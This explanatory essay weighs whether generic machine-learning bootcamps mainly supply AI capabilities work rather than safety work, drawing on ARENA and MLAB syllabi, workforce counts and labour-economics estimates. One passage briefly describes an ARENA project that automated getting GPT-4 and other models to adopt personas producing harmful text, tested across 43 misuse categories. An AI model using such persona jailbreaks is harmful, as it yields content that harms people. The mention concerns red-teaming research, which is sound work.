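# Whether general machine-learning bootcamps add to AI capabilities rather than AI safety

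## What ML bootcamps teach, and what counts as capabilities or safety work

In machine learning (ML), programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. An ML bootcamp is a short, intensive, practical course in building and training such programs. Most bootcamps aim to get people into industry jobs. Since about 2022, people worried about the risks of AI have also run a smaller number of their own, which teach many of the same techniques to students who hope to make AI safer.

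People in AI safety disagree about whether general ML bootcamps do harm. Some argue that a course that doesn't teach AI's dangers mainly supplies engineers to the companies making AI more powerful, which speeds up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Others reply that a few more trained people make little difference, or that some of them later move into safety work.

### Generic courses

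An ordinary ML course typically lasts between a few weeks full-time and half a year of evenings. Applicants need some programming experience, usually in Python, and school or first-year university mathematics. Students start by cleaning data and fitting simple statistical models, go on to neural networks (the layered, adjustable functions behind modern AI), and finish with a project in which they use a trained model in an application. They usually pay the fees themselves, though an employer or a public training scheme sometimes does. Providers advertise the courses as preparation for jobs such as data scientist, data engineer and ML engineer. A course of this sort is a generic ML bootcamp if it teaches nothing about catastrophic risk or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

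The advertised job titles cover quite different work. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) sorted US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 by whether the duties contributed directly to building AI systems. Data scientist was the most common occupation among the AI-building postings, but only 52% of all data scientist postings qualified, compared with 94% for ML engineers. On those figures, a graduate who gets a data scientist job has about an even chance of building AI, which here includes a bank's fraud detector as well as a new large language model.

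### Alignment-focused courses

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) is an early example of the other type. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, co-organised the first round in January 2022 with 28 participants and planned a second for about 40 that August. The bootcamp wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, had them program in pairs for about eight hours a day, and paid for their travel, housing and food.

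ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, drew on MLAB's curriculum and runs in London. Its second round lasted six weeks in May and June 2023, and 16 people answered the exit survey. ML4Good runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people, free apart from travel. For spring 2026 it advertised four technical camps, in Western Europe, Central Europe, South Africa and Canada, and two camps on governance and strategy for people heading into policy, operations or media work.

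*ARENA 2.0* (O'Rourke and McDougall) gives the day-by-day syllabus of the 2023 round. The last column below is a rough judgement because generic courses differ so much.

| Part | Days | What students worked on | Would a generic course teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML basics | 5 | Neural networks, optimisation, and backpropagation (the calculation of how each part of a network should change to reduce its error) | Yes |
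| Transformers and interpretability | 8 | Building a transformer, the design behind large language models, from scratch; then studying what goes on inside trained ones | Transformers often, interpretability rarely |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | Training by reward, from simple table-based methods up to training on human feedback | Sometimes |
| Training at scale | 4 | Graphics chips, and splitting one training run across many machines | Sometimes, in advanced courses |

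Sixteen of the course's 24 taught days covered basics, reinforcement learning and training at scale, which an ordinary AI employer would value. The other eight days began with building a transformer from scratch, which is no more specific to safety than those topics, and then covered interpretability. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic, which do both capabilities and safety work, contacted the organisers straight after the course to ask about promising participants.

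ARENA was distinctive mostly for what it offered outside the core exercises. Participants shared an office with alignment researchers, heard talks from people in safety jobs, and held reading groups on competing research agendas. They finished with a project of their own. One group studied how a maze-solving network had learned the wrong goal. Another automated a method for getting GPT-4 and other models to adopt characters that would produce harmful text, and tested it across 43 categories of misuse. The organisers did not strictly require projects on alignment, but every participant chose one.

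### Where capabilities work ends and safety work begins

Capabilities work is research and engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work, which includes alignment, is research, engineering or policy work whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI. Because the first definition depends on effect and the second on aim, a project can meet both if its staff want to make AI safer but mostly make it able to do more.

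Training a model from human feedback is a case of this. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*, in such a way that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is one half, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. In the last step, the engineers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score well. Alignment researchers adopted the method to get systems to do what people want when nobody can write that down as a rule. It also helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that people pay for. An engineer who can run the procedure can use the same code to train a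 model to refuse to help with a weapon or to keep customers subscribed, changing only the preference data.

Interpretability research tries to work out how a network reaches its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. This could help safety by letting developers catch a model with wrong or hidden aims before those aims show in its behaviour. But a researcher who finds out why a network fails at a task has often also found where to improve it. Interpretability leads to stronger models less directly than human feedback does, and it is hard to tell how much it has contributed to them so far.

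The size of the safety field depends on where one draws the line between safety and capabilities work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a list of safety organisations with an estimate of staff for each, counts full-time interpretability teams as safety teams. The organisations it lists under interpretability have about 120 people, or a fifth of its technical total. Someone who thinks interpretability mostly helps capabilities would count those people as capabilities staff instead.

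### How many people do each kind of work

The same analysis estimates that the safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The equivalent estimate for 2022 was 400. The author checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they call an intuitive guess.

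Several readers thought the total was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, while the list has 30. Another noticed that the new edition had higher numbers for past years than the old one, and inferred that the current count might be short by 50 to 100%. That inference is weakened by a change of method, which accounts for part of the increase. The author now assumes that every organisation has been its present size since it opened. The author did accept that the total could be too low for a different reason, because companies may have many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

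*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, gives a second count, covering safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai made the estimate at the columnist's request, using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. It counted 119 at Anthropic alone, compared with 40 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

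Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions. Glass.ai included people who work on security or on chatbots' effects on users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic added that safety work is spread across all its key teams, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check. Even so, using Glass.ai's figure instead of the roughly 105 people the 2025 analysis lists at these companies would add fewer than 300 to the worldwide total.

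*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites two organisations in the field, Kairos and Constellation, which expect about 2,000 people to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 through other fellowships. These people can't be added to the 1,100 because fellowships are temporary training posts, and some fellows will leave the field or return to their degrees. There is no estimate of staff for 2026, but if the growth rates in the 2025 analysis held for another year (21% for technical staff, about 30% for the rest), the field would have nearly 1,400 full-time people. This extrapolation has all the weaknesses of the 2025 count.

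Figures for capabilities work are cruder because the available counts cover much wider groups. Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States, or about 0.3% of all workers, held AI development jobs in March 2026. They had experts label 1,023 job postings, used these labels to help build and train a classifier, and ran it on all postings. They then multiplied the share of AI-building postings in each occupation by the number of people employed in it.

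This assumes that current staff divide up the same way as vacancies. The two authors acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives some reason to doubt it, warning in its own work on AI companies' vacancies that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. The choice of definition affects the estimate even more. CSET's earlier method, which counted whole occupations, would give nearly 28 million AI workers.

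Even the narrower figure is far too broad to use as a count of capabilities researchers. It includes project managers, people who build applications on other companies' models, and engineers whose safety work involves building AI systems.

Subtracting Glass.ai's 373 from the four companies' 11,000 staff gives a tighter figure of about 10,600 people. For those companies, this is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it still includes lawyers, salespeople and office staff. But it leaves out Meta, the Chinese developers and the universities, so the worldwide number of people advancing the most capable models could be higher or lower.

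The argument about bootcamps depends heavily on which of these figures is used. CSET's estimate gives almost 500 AI developers for every safety worker, but it compares a national workforce with a worldwide one. Within the four companies the ratio is about 28 to one, and excluding lawyers and salespeople would lower it further. The jobs that generic ML bootcamps advertise mostly belong to CSET's larger group of developers, and few have much to do with frontier models.

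### The worry about courses meant to help

Field-building is the effort to increase the number and quality of people in safety work, and field-builders have worried for some time that it could backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that field-builders may steer someone into work with a negative impact. It considers such outcomes significantly rarer than good ones, but it is a field-builder itself, so it is not a neutral judge.

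In 2023 a reader who had skimmed the ARENA organisers' report commented, "Sounds like you successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". McDougall conceded that the report should have addressed this concern, and replied mainly by explaining how participants were selected. The organisers had advertised where they expected to find people who already knew about alignment, and had tested that knowledge in interviews. In the exit survey, the median participant put the probability of a career in technical safety at over 70%, although McDougall granted that such answers are not necessarily a good guide. In 2022 Redwood Research had similarly told applicants that it would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or on other causes within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

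Selecting participants doesn't limit who can use a bootcamp's published material. More than 2,800 people had by then visited the website with ARENA's exercises without being interviewed. O'Rourke and McDougall saw some danger in this. They put off writing new core material on attacks against models, evaluations and the oversight of advanced systems, both because they wanted more help from experts and because good teaching material on any of these subjects might assist capabilities research if it spread widely. When Redwood advertised the second round of MLAB, it had not made any of the program's material public.

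One participant in the 2023 course doubted that any of this could remove the problem, because people competent enough for technical safety research will nearly always have the skills for capabilities work too. Field-builders therefore had to ask whether courses meant to help safety also train people who go on to advance capabilities. The question applies even more to a generic ML bootcamp, which does not select for an interest in safety.

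## The argument, premise by premise

The case against generic ML bootcamps has five premises:

1. The course gives students skills that employers doing capabilities work want.
2. Because the course teaches nothing about alignment, students leave with no knowledge of safety problems, no motive to work on them and no contacts in the field.
3. Graduates go where the jobs and the pay are, which is mostly outside safety.
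4. Some of the capabilities work they do would not have happened without the course.
5. The graduates who later move into safety work do not make up for this.

Most people who make this argument give it a sentence or two in a forum post or comment and rarely state every step. No paper or long essay seems to make the full case against generic courses, so the five premises are pieced together from shorter remarks, most of them about programmes that do teach alignment.

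### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument was about the effective altruism movement, not courses. In about 2022, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *agrippa's Shortform*, the pseudonymous user agrippa called capabilities research the "single worst thing" they could do and asked why they kept meeting effective altruists who did it. They suspected that the movement was sending a considerable number of people into capabilities jobs. They had no figures, and said it would help to know how many people had entered these jobs through the movement compared with other routes.

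Training programmes soon came under the same suspicion. Ryan Kidd is the director of MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety. In 2022 he published *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*, in which he asked for more courses like ARENA and for organisations that would recruit established ML researchers into alignment. He warned that these organisations would need strong vetting "to avoid accidentally furthering AI capabilities".

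A comment on that post extends the worry to bootcamps. Kidd probably wrote it, since it recommends safeguards that he later described at MATS. It must date from after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because it mentions the resulting loss of funding. The comment suggests that programmes like MLAB might improve participants' chances of getting capabilities jobs, and might therefore do too little for alignment compared with how much they speed up AI. It gives no figures to support this. It proposes making applicants take an introductory safety course first, interviewing them about their motives, choosing people who already have ML skills, and paying about 30% less than a technology internship so that less committed people go elsewhere.

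Another comment in the same discussion comes closest to the general argument, although it was about a proposed safety hub in China. Its writer thought that training people does more harm than good if they are happy to take capabilities jobs and would not push their employers to care more about safety. That description fits most students on a generic course fairly well.

By May 2023 such criticism was common enough that Kidd answered it in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). One of the three complaints he listed was that MATS furthers capabilities research and hype by bringing people into AI who would not otherwise be there. He mainly replied that most participants would have ended up in AI anyway. The median participant was a master's or doctoral student in ML, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

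This reply is good when applied to a doctoral student in ML, but weaker when applied to a physicist. Kidd supported it by citing participants' backgrounds, but did not report what happened to similar applicants whom MATS rejected. He also pointed to how MATS selected its participants. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety channels, and required background knowledge of AI safety, which he noted that MLAB had not. Its grants were well below what the median participant could earn in an industry internship. Finally, he argued that one more safety researcher is worth several capabilities researchers.

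More recently, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes "talent pipelines", technical results, funding and publicity among the ways safety efforts could speed up AI. The author puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at about 60%, without much confidence in the number. The post also notes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, helping to start those companies could easily have done more harm than any training course has, but we can infer little from that about the effect of supplying them with one more engineer.

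### What each premise requires

The first premise, about skills, is easy to accept for AI jobs in general. It is much less certain for work on the most capable models, because few of the jobs that generic courses advertise involve such work. Since the worry is about very powerful systems, the argument needs either some graduates to join frontier developers or an indirect route. For example, graduates might take over routine work and free more experienced engineers to move to a frontier company, or they might build products whose revenue helps fund larger models. People who make the argument rarely say which route they have in mind.

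The second premise contains three claims, about knowledge, motive and contacts. There is some evidence that contacts matter a great deal. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written in 2026 by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without being shown a list. 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Only 2%, or seven people, named MLAB or REMIX, a bootcamp on interpretability.

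This does not show that technical courses have little influence. MLAB was new and had taught fewer than a hundred people, so seven mentions may be a lot for its size. The survey also has general weaknesses. Coefficient Giving asked about influences that included its own grantees, and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruitment. It surveyed mostly people who had entered the field or were close to doing so, so it largely missed those who encountered the same influences and went elsewhere.

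Individual careers show the role of contacts more clearly. Max Nadeau, now a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, learned practical ML at university through someone he met there. At a small retreat, he met someone who offered him a job as a teaching assistant on Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He expected to stay in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks and became an intern at Redwood. Someone taking an ordinary evening course in ML is unlikely to get an offer like that.

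Marius Hobbhahn's career is evidence on the other side. In his first week of university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in ML to prepare for safety work, and later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research. He already had the motive, so he needed only technical skill from his degrees. A generic bootcamp could also provide that skill to a student who arrives worried about AI. The second premise is therefore true of what the course provides, but not of every student who takes it. Students who arrive with that worry are probably a small minority on a generic course, though nobody seems to have counted them.

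For the third premise, the imbalance in jobs is large by every available count, including the 28-to-one ratio within four leading companies. Graduates who want safety work may also fail to get it. According to 80,000 Hours, some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for, and those few tend to receive several offers. So excellent candidates can be scarce even when there are more ordinary ones than jobs. Someone fresh from a generic bootcamp, with no research experience or knowledge of the field, will usually be an ordinary candidate.

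The fourth premise is about the counterfactual effect, and it's easy to overstate because it requires two subtractions. The first removes graduates who would have found capabilities jobs without the course. The second removes displacement, meaning posts that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled. The added capabilities work per graduate is then roughly

(c − c₀) × (1 − d),

where c is the share of graduates who take capabilities jobs, c₀ is the share who would have done so anyway, and d is the share of the extra posts that employers would have filled equally well.

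Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a course's 100 graduates take capabilities jobs, and that 20 of those 30 would have done so without the course. The course has then moved ten people into capabilities work. If employers would have filled eight of those ten jobs just as well with other people, the course has added the work of two people. Counting all 30 jobs would overstate the effect fifteenfold. Kidd's reply that participants would have entered AI anyway applies to the 20, and the reply that companies would have hired someone else applies to the eight. Either could reduce the effect to almost nothing, depending on how much a shortage of trained people holds back AI.

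*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* addresses the related objection that one person is unlikely to help the labs make real progress on capabilities. That is probably true of nearly every bootcamp graduate. But it doesn't settle the question for a course with thousands of graduates, because small effects add up, and most individual safety workers also have little effect.

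The fifth premise is about later careers. One person who replied to agrippa thought that for many people capabilities work is the best preparation for safety work, and that splitting a career evenly between the two is probably much better than never working on AI. agrippa doubted that most people with this plan ever moved on to safety work, but neither of them had data. Kidd counted participants who went back to industry as successes if they gained skills that later got them alignment jobs.

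The timing of moves into safety work matters as well as the number. If an engineer spends five years making models stronger and the next five making them safer, the harm comes before the benefit. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years should therefore give less weight to late moves. But an engineer who arrives with five years' experience may be far more useful than a beginner.

### Three different conclusions

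People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and the conclusions don't need the same support.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The course does little for safety | Marketable skills, no safety teaching or contacts, and jobs mostly outside safety (premises 1 to 3) | A sizeable share of graduates going into safety work |
| The course does net harm | All five premises, and the assumption that faster capabilities progress is bad | Heavy displacement, enough later moves into safety, or large benefits from faster AI |
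| The money would do more good elsewhere | A comparison with other uses of the same money | Other uses having no greater effect |

The first conclusion is modest and probably right for most generic courses. It is more secure for graduates' first jobs than for their whole careers, because enough later moves into safety could overturn it. It also doesn't make a course bad, since good courses in other subjects, such as cookery, do little for AI safety too.

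Net harm is much harder to establish because it depends on six claims. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and the claims were independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 26% (0.8⁶). The real claims are matters of degree and are probably not independent, so the figure is only illustrative. But it shows why someone can find every claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

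The third conclusion can hold even if generic courses do no harm. A funder could decide that a course is slightly useful and still prefer to spend the money on something else. This matters for charities and governments, but much less when students pay their own fees, as they usually do on generic courses, because most of them would not otherwise have given that money to safety research.

Even when a safety funder is paying, the comparison is hard to make with data. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audits 17 programmes in a field that has received at least $70 million. None had published a comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants. Those that estimated their counterfactual effect did so by asking participants. A funder who moves money from a generic course to an alignment-focused one is therefore relying on judgement, though not a difficult one if safety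 is the only goal.

### Whether faster progress is bad

Most people who use the argument assume that faster progress is bad, because any delay gives safety researchers more time.

Some people reject this because delaying AI also harms people. A commenter who replied to agrippa said that AI could help with poverty and health, and that slowing it down could harm those who would benefit. The commenter added that, under a worldview they did not share, delay also matters because the universe is expanding, so starting space settlement later puts some resources permanently out of reach. A reader of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* similarly objected that safety work may have delayed AI's benefits or made them less likely to arrive at all. The post's author replied that a delay is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, on which the very long-run future matters most,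 and that permanent stagnation is unlikely.

This disagreement is partly about whose lives count. Suppose a year's delay cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, that would save 8 million lives in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent 15% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 9 million more deaths, making it slightly worse than no delay. Someone who also counts future generations would strongly favour the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is much smaller would oppose it.

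Others agree that advanced AI is dangerous but don't want to slow all of it. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* critically discusses proposals to speed up the specific abilities that would help with safety research, so that AI systems could take over that research sooner. These proposals are a poor defence of generic bootcamps, because bootcamp graduates build whatever their employers ask for.

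Another common argument is that careful people should take jobs at leading AI companies because less careful people would otherwise fill them. The commenter who raised the downsides of delay found this argument very strong, and credited safety-minded staff with setting up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, a career review informed by a survey of experts about roles that advance capabilities, describes many of the considerations as highly debated. The argument doesn't apply to a typical graduate of a general bootcamp, who has no particular reason to be more careful than other applicants.

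Some people also see safety and capabilities work as parts of one job. An episode of the SSC Podcast mocks the resulting closeness by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace go to the same parties, but it concedes that staff at DeepMind and OpenAI probably see building AI and aligning it as complementary. Four years after the original thread, one of the people who had argued with agrippa wrote that agrippa had been much closer to the truth, but that both should have asked first whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research. That problem is less serious for generic bootcamps than for ARENA or MATS, because few graduates of generic bootcamps do anything that would count as alignment research under any definition.

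### Why generic courses are the easier target

Kidd's replies on behalf of MATS mostly don't apply to a generic course, which doesn't select for interest in safety or try to be less attractive than the industry.

His claim that participants would have entered AI anyway is also harder to apply to general bootcamps. MATS mostly chose people who already had advanced technical training, whereas many general courses are marketed as a way into AI for people from other occupations. If the marketing is accurate, many graduates would not otherwise have found AI jobs. If it's exaggerated, the courses add few people to capabilities work, but they also give students little for their money. Experienced programmers whose employers send them to update their skills are an exception, since many would have learned the same things at work.

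Alignment-focused courses can't rely completely on selection. In the discussion of Kidd's 2022 list, someone who helped run a winter ML bootcamp worried that applicants might fake an interest in alignment to get free training. Still, a course that checks for this interest, even imperfectly, should admit fewer people who lack it than a course that doesn't check. The teaching and the people they meet also give students some reason to stay in the field.

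A graduate of an alignment-focused course could do more harm than a graduate of a generic one, because frontier developers want to hire people from alignment-focused courses, as the recruiters' interest in ARENA suggests. One who joins a team training the next large model could advance capabilities much more than a generic graduate in an ordinary data job. A generic course is still more likely than an alignment-focused one to help capabilities more than safety, but each of its graduates probably contributes little to the systems people worry about.

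## Whether more trained people speed up AI capabilities

The argument's fourth premise is that graduates do some capabilities work that would not have happened without the course. How much they add depends first on the kind of work they do. Frontier research develops the next generation of the most capable models by designing training methods, preparing data and running large-scale experiments. Product work uses an existing model, usually by paying its developer for access, to build something such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool for searching contracts. A product can make a lot of money without making any model more capable.

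### Where graduates probably end up

No published figures seem to show how many graduates of general bootcamps enter each kind of work, but job vacancies suggest that few start in frontier research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related roles. The research share is higher at Google DeepMind, at 36% of open roles according to *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter. One reason is that Google already has a sales organisation to sell DeepMind's models.

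Frontier companies also seem to have few openings for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small analysis of vacancies at AI safety organisations, found that only 11 of 69 roles specified a minimum level of experience, with a median of four years among those 11. The share of early-career roles on Anthropic's public job board was nearly the same as at the safety organisations. This evidence is thin, but it fits the job titles that generic courses advertise. Most graduates who get AI jobs probably build products or work with data at ordinary firms. Those who were excellent programmers before the course are more likely to be exceptions.

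### How displacement works

When a bootcamp graduate displaces another applicant, this affects who fills other jobs too. Suppose a company fills its only vacancy with a graduate instead of a slightly weaker applicant. The company gains only the difference in ability between the two. The other applicant then looks elsewhere and may displace a third person. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and the course has added a worker only in the second case.

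In a simple model of a labour market, extra applicants push pay down a little, so employers create some posts and some existing workers leave. The share of new entrants who add to total employment is

D / (D + S),

where D is the percentage by which employers want more workers when pay falls by 1%, and S is the percentage by which fewer people want the work. If D and S are equal, half the new entrants add to the total. If workers respond three times as strongly as employers, only a quarter do. There seem to be no good estimates of D or S for AI jobs.

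Many applicants want to work at the frontier companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that more clients of one interview-coaching service were preparing for Anthropic than for any other company. About as many were preparing for OpenAI (16%) as for Google (17%).

However, AI companies are growing so fast that they may hire every good candidate they can find, in which case one more good candidate would not displace anyone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which means hiring about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

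Both can be true if most applicants fall below the employer's standard, as they do for safety jobs. A new bootcamp graduate is then more likely to add to the number of applicants than to fill a vacancy.

### A four-factor estimate

A rough estimate of what a course adds is

added capabilities work = graduates × share entering capabilities work × share of those jobs that would have stayed unfilled × productivity relative to a median researcher.

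The third factor combines the two subtractions in the earlier formula, for graduates who would have found such jobs anyway and for displacement.

Take an invented example in which 1,000 people graduate and 20% of them, or 200, enter capabilities work. A quarter of those jobs, or 50, would otherwise have stayed empty. Each graduate gets a fifth as much done as a median researcher, so the course adds the work of ten median researchers:

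1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 10.

Since the formula only multiplies, doubling any factor doubles the answer. The factor with the widest range of plausible values therefore matters most. The ranges below are rough judgements, and the fourth column shows the effect of changing one factor at a time while keeping the others as in the example.

| Factor | Example | Believable range | Researchers added | Data |
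|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share entering capabilities work | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 1 to 20 | Vacancy counts, but no graduate outcomes |
| Share of jobs otherwise unfilled | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 20 | None that measures it |
| Productivity relative to a median researcher | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 2.5 to 25 | None for bootcamp graduates |

The unfilled share has the widest range (fiftyfold) and the worst data. The 1,000 graduates add 0.01 researchers if all three factors are at their low values, and 100 if all three are at their high values. Only the number of graduates is easy to find out, since every provider knows how many it has.

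The first range also depends on what counts as capabilities work. The share is near the top of the range if everyone who builds AI products counts, and near the bottom or below it if only frontier researchers do. Under the narrower definition, though, each person counted matters more to the systems people worry about.

### What limits frontier progress

Ten extra researchers would matter most if a shortage of people were holding frontier companies back. The companies' spending suggests that computing power, or compute, is a bigger constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Labour's share of costs in research and development as a whole is around 70%, according to US data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

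If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of the cost shows how much a small percentage increase in that input would add to research effort. With labour at a third of the cost, 1% more researchers would add about a third of a percent.

This lets us estimate how much sooner progress would come with the ten extra researchers. Suppose that frontier developers have 5,000 median researchers between them (another invented number). Adding ten increases that number by 0.2% and research effort by about 0.07%. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes them about 1% more efficient. On those figures, ten researchers would bring progress forward by about five hours, and a hundred by about two days.

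Even this estimate is probably too high for a generic bootcamp, because it assumes that all ten people go into frontier research and remain 0.2% of a quickly growing workforce. But it leaves out any later speedup from sooner having AI systems that help with research.

Epoch AI found from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users. An episode in August 2026 suggests that its researchers have more experiments in mind than they can run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company imposed new security rules on work with its Astra model, the compute allocated to Astra in one type of training fell by 59%. Researchers used more compute on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If researchers always have something else to run, adding people would mostly lengthen the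 wait for machines. However, this inference rests on one week at one company, and better researchers might choose better experiments.

A few exceptional people may matter more than either compute or ordinary labour. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 41 publicly reported moves between frontier companies from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta hired 24 of the 41, including 13 in June 2025. Companies would have little reason to compete this hard for particular people if several ordinary engineers could get the same results. However, the list comes from press reports, which rarely cover an ordinary engineer changing jobs. If exceptional people do most of the important work, the median researcher contributes much less than the average one, and ten median researchers account for a smaller share of the work than of the headcount.

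Ordinary engineering is still necessary. OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps that includes writing evaluations, building infrastructure and catching bugs, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. But the company increasingly gives this work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

### How far labour and compute can replace each other

Economists have tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined the two inputs in a standard formula for research effort *F*:

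F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, a company can fairly easily make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. When σ is close to 0, compute and labour are like cars and drivers, and more of one is little use without more of the other.

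The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if companies can swap one for the other, compute per employee should have risen by more than the relative price fell. The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024.

The first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute can easily replace each other. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments need more compute as the models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though in theory σ can't be negative.

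The two results have very different implications for large increases in research labour. If labour is a third of the cost and compute is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by about 30% when σ is 2.58. When σ is zero and the company started with a balanced mix of labour and compute, doubling the number of researchers has no effect. A hundredfold increase in research labour, which only AI could supply, raises research effort about twentyfold in the first case and still has no effect in the second.

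For something as small as a bootcamp, σ matters less than which input is scarce. If σ is near zero, each new researcher adds almost nothing when companies lack compute, but more than the cost share implies when they lack people. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Staff numbers grew more slowly, so people could in principle become the scarce input. But the compute used to train a model has also grown four- to fivefold a year, so the number of large experiments per researcher may not be rising.

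The data are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu used total headcounts, which include sales and office staff as well as researchers. They also assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different later estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate in particular could be badly off.

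Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would also help with the four-factor estimate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how much labour and compute depend on each other, though inputs in other industries often do to some extent.

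If many of the best improvements have clear benefits only in large models, a graduate who works outside the frontier companies, at an ordinary firm with a few graphics chips, is unlikely to find them. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, treats whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones as a central question. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at frontier scale.

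### What automation has done to junior work

AI systems now do much of the routine programming that a company might once have given to a new graduate. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the amount of code is a poor measure of progress because code can be long, trivial or soon replaced. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated their own productivity gain at between 1.4 and 2 times.

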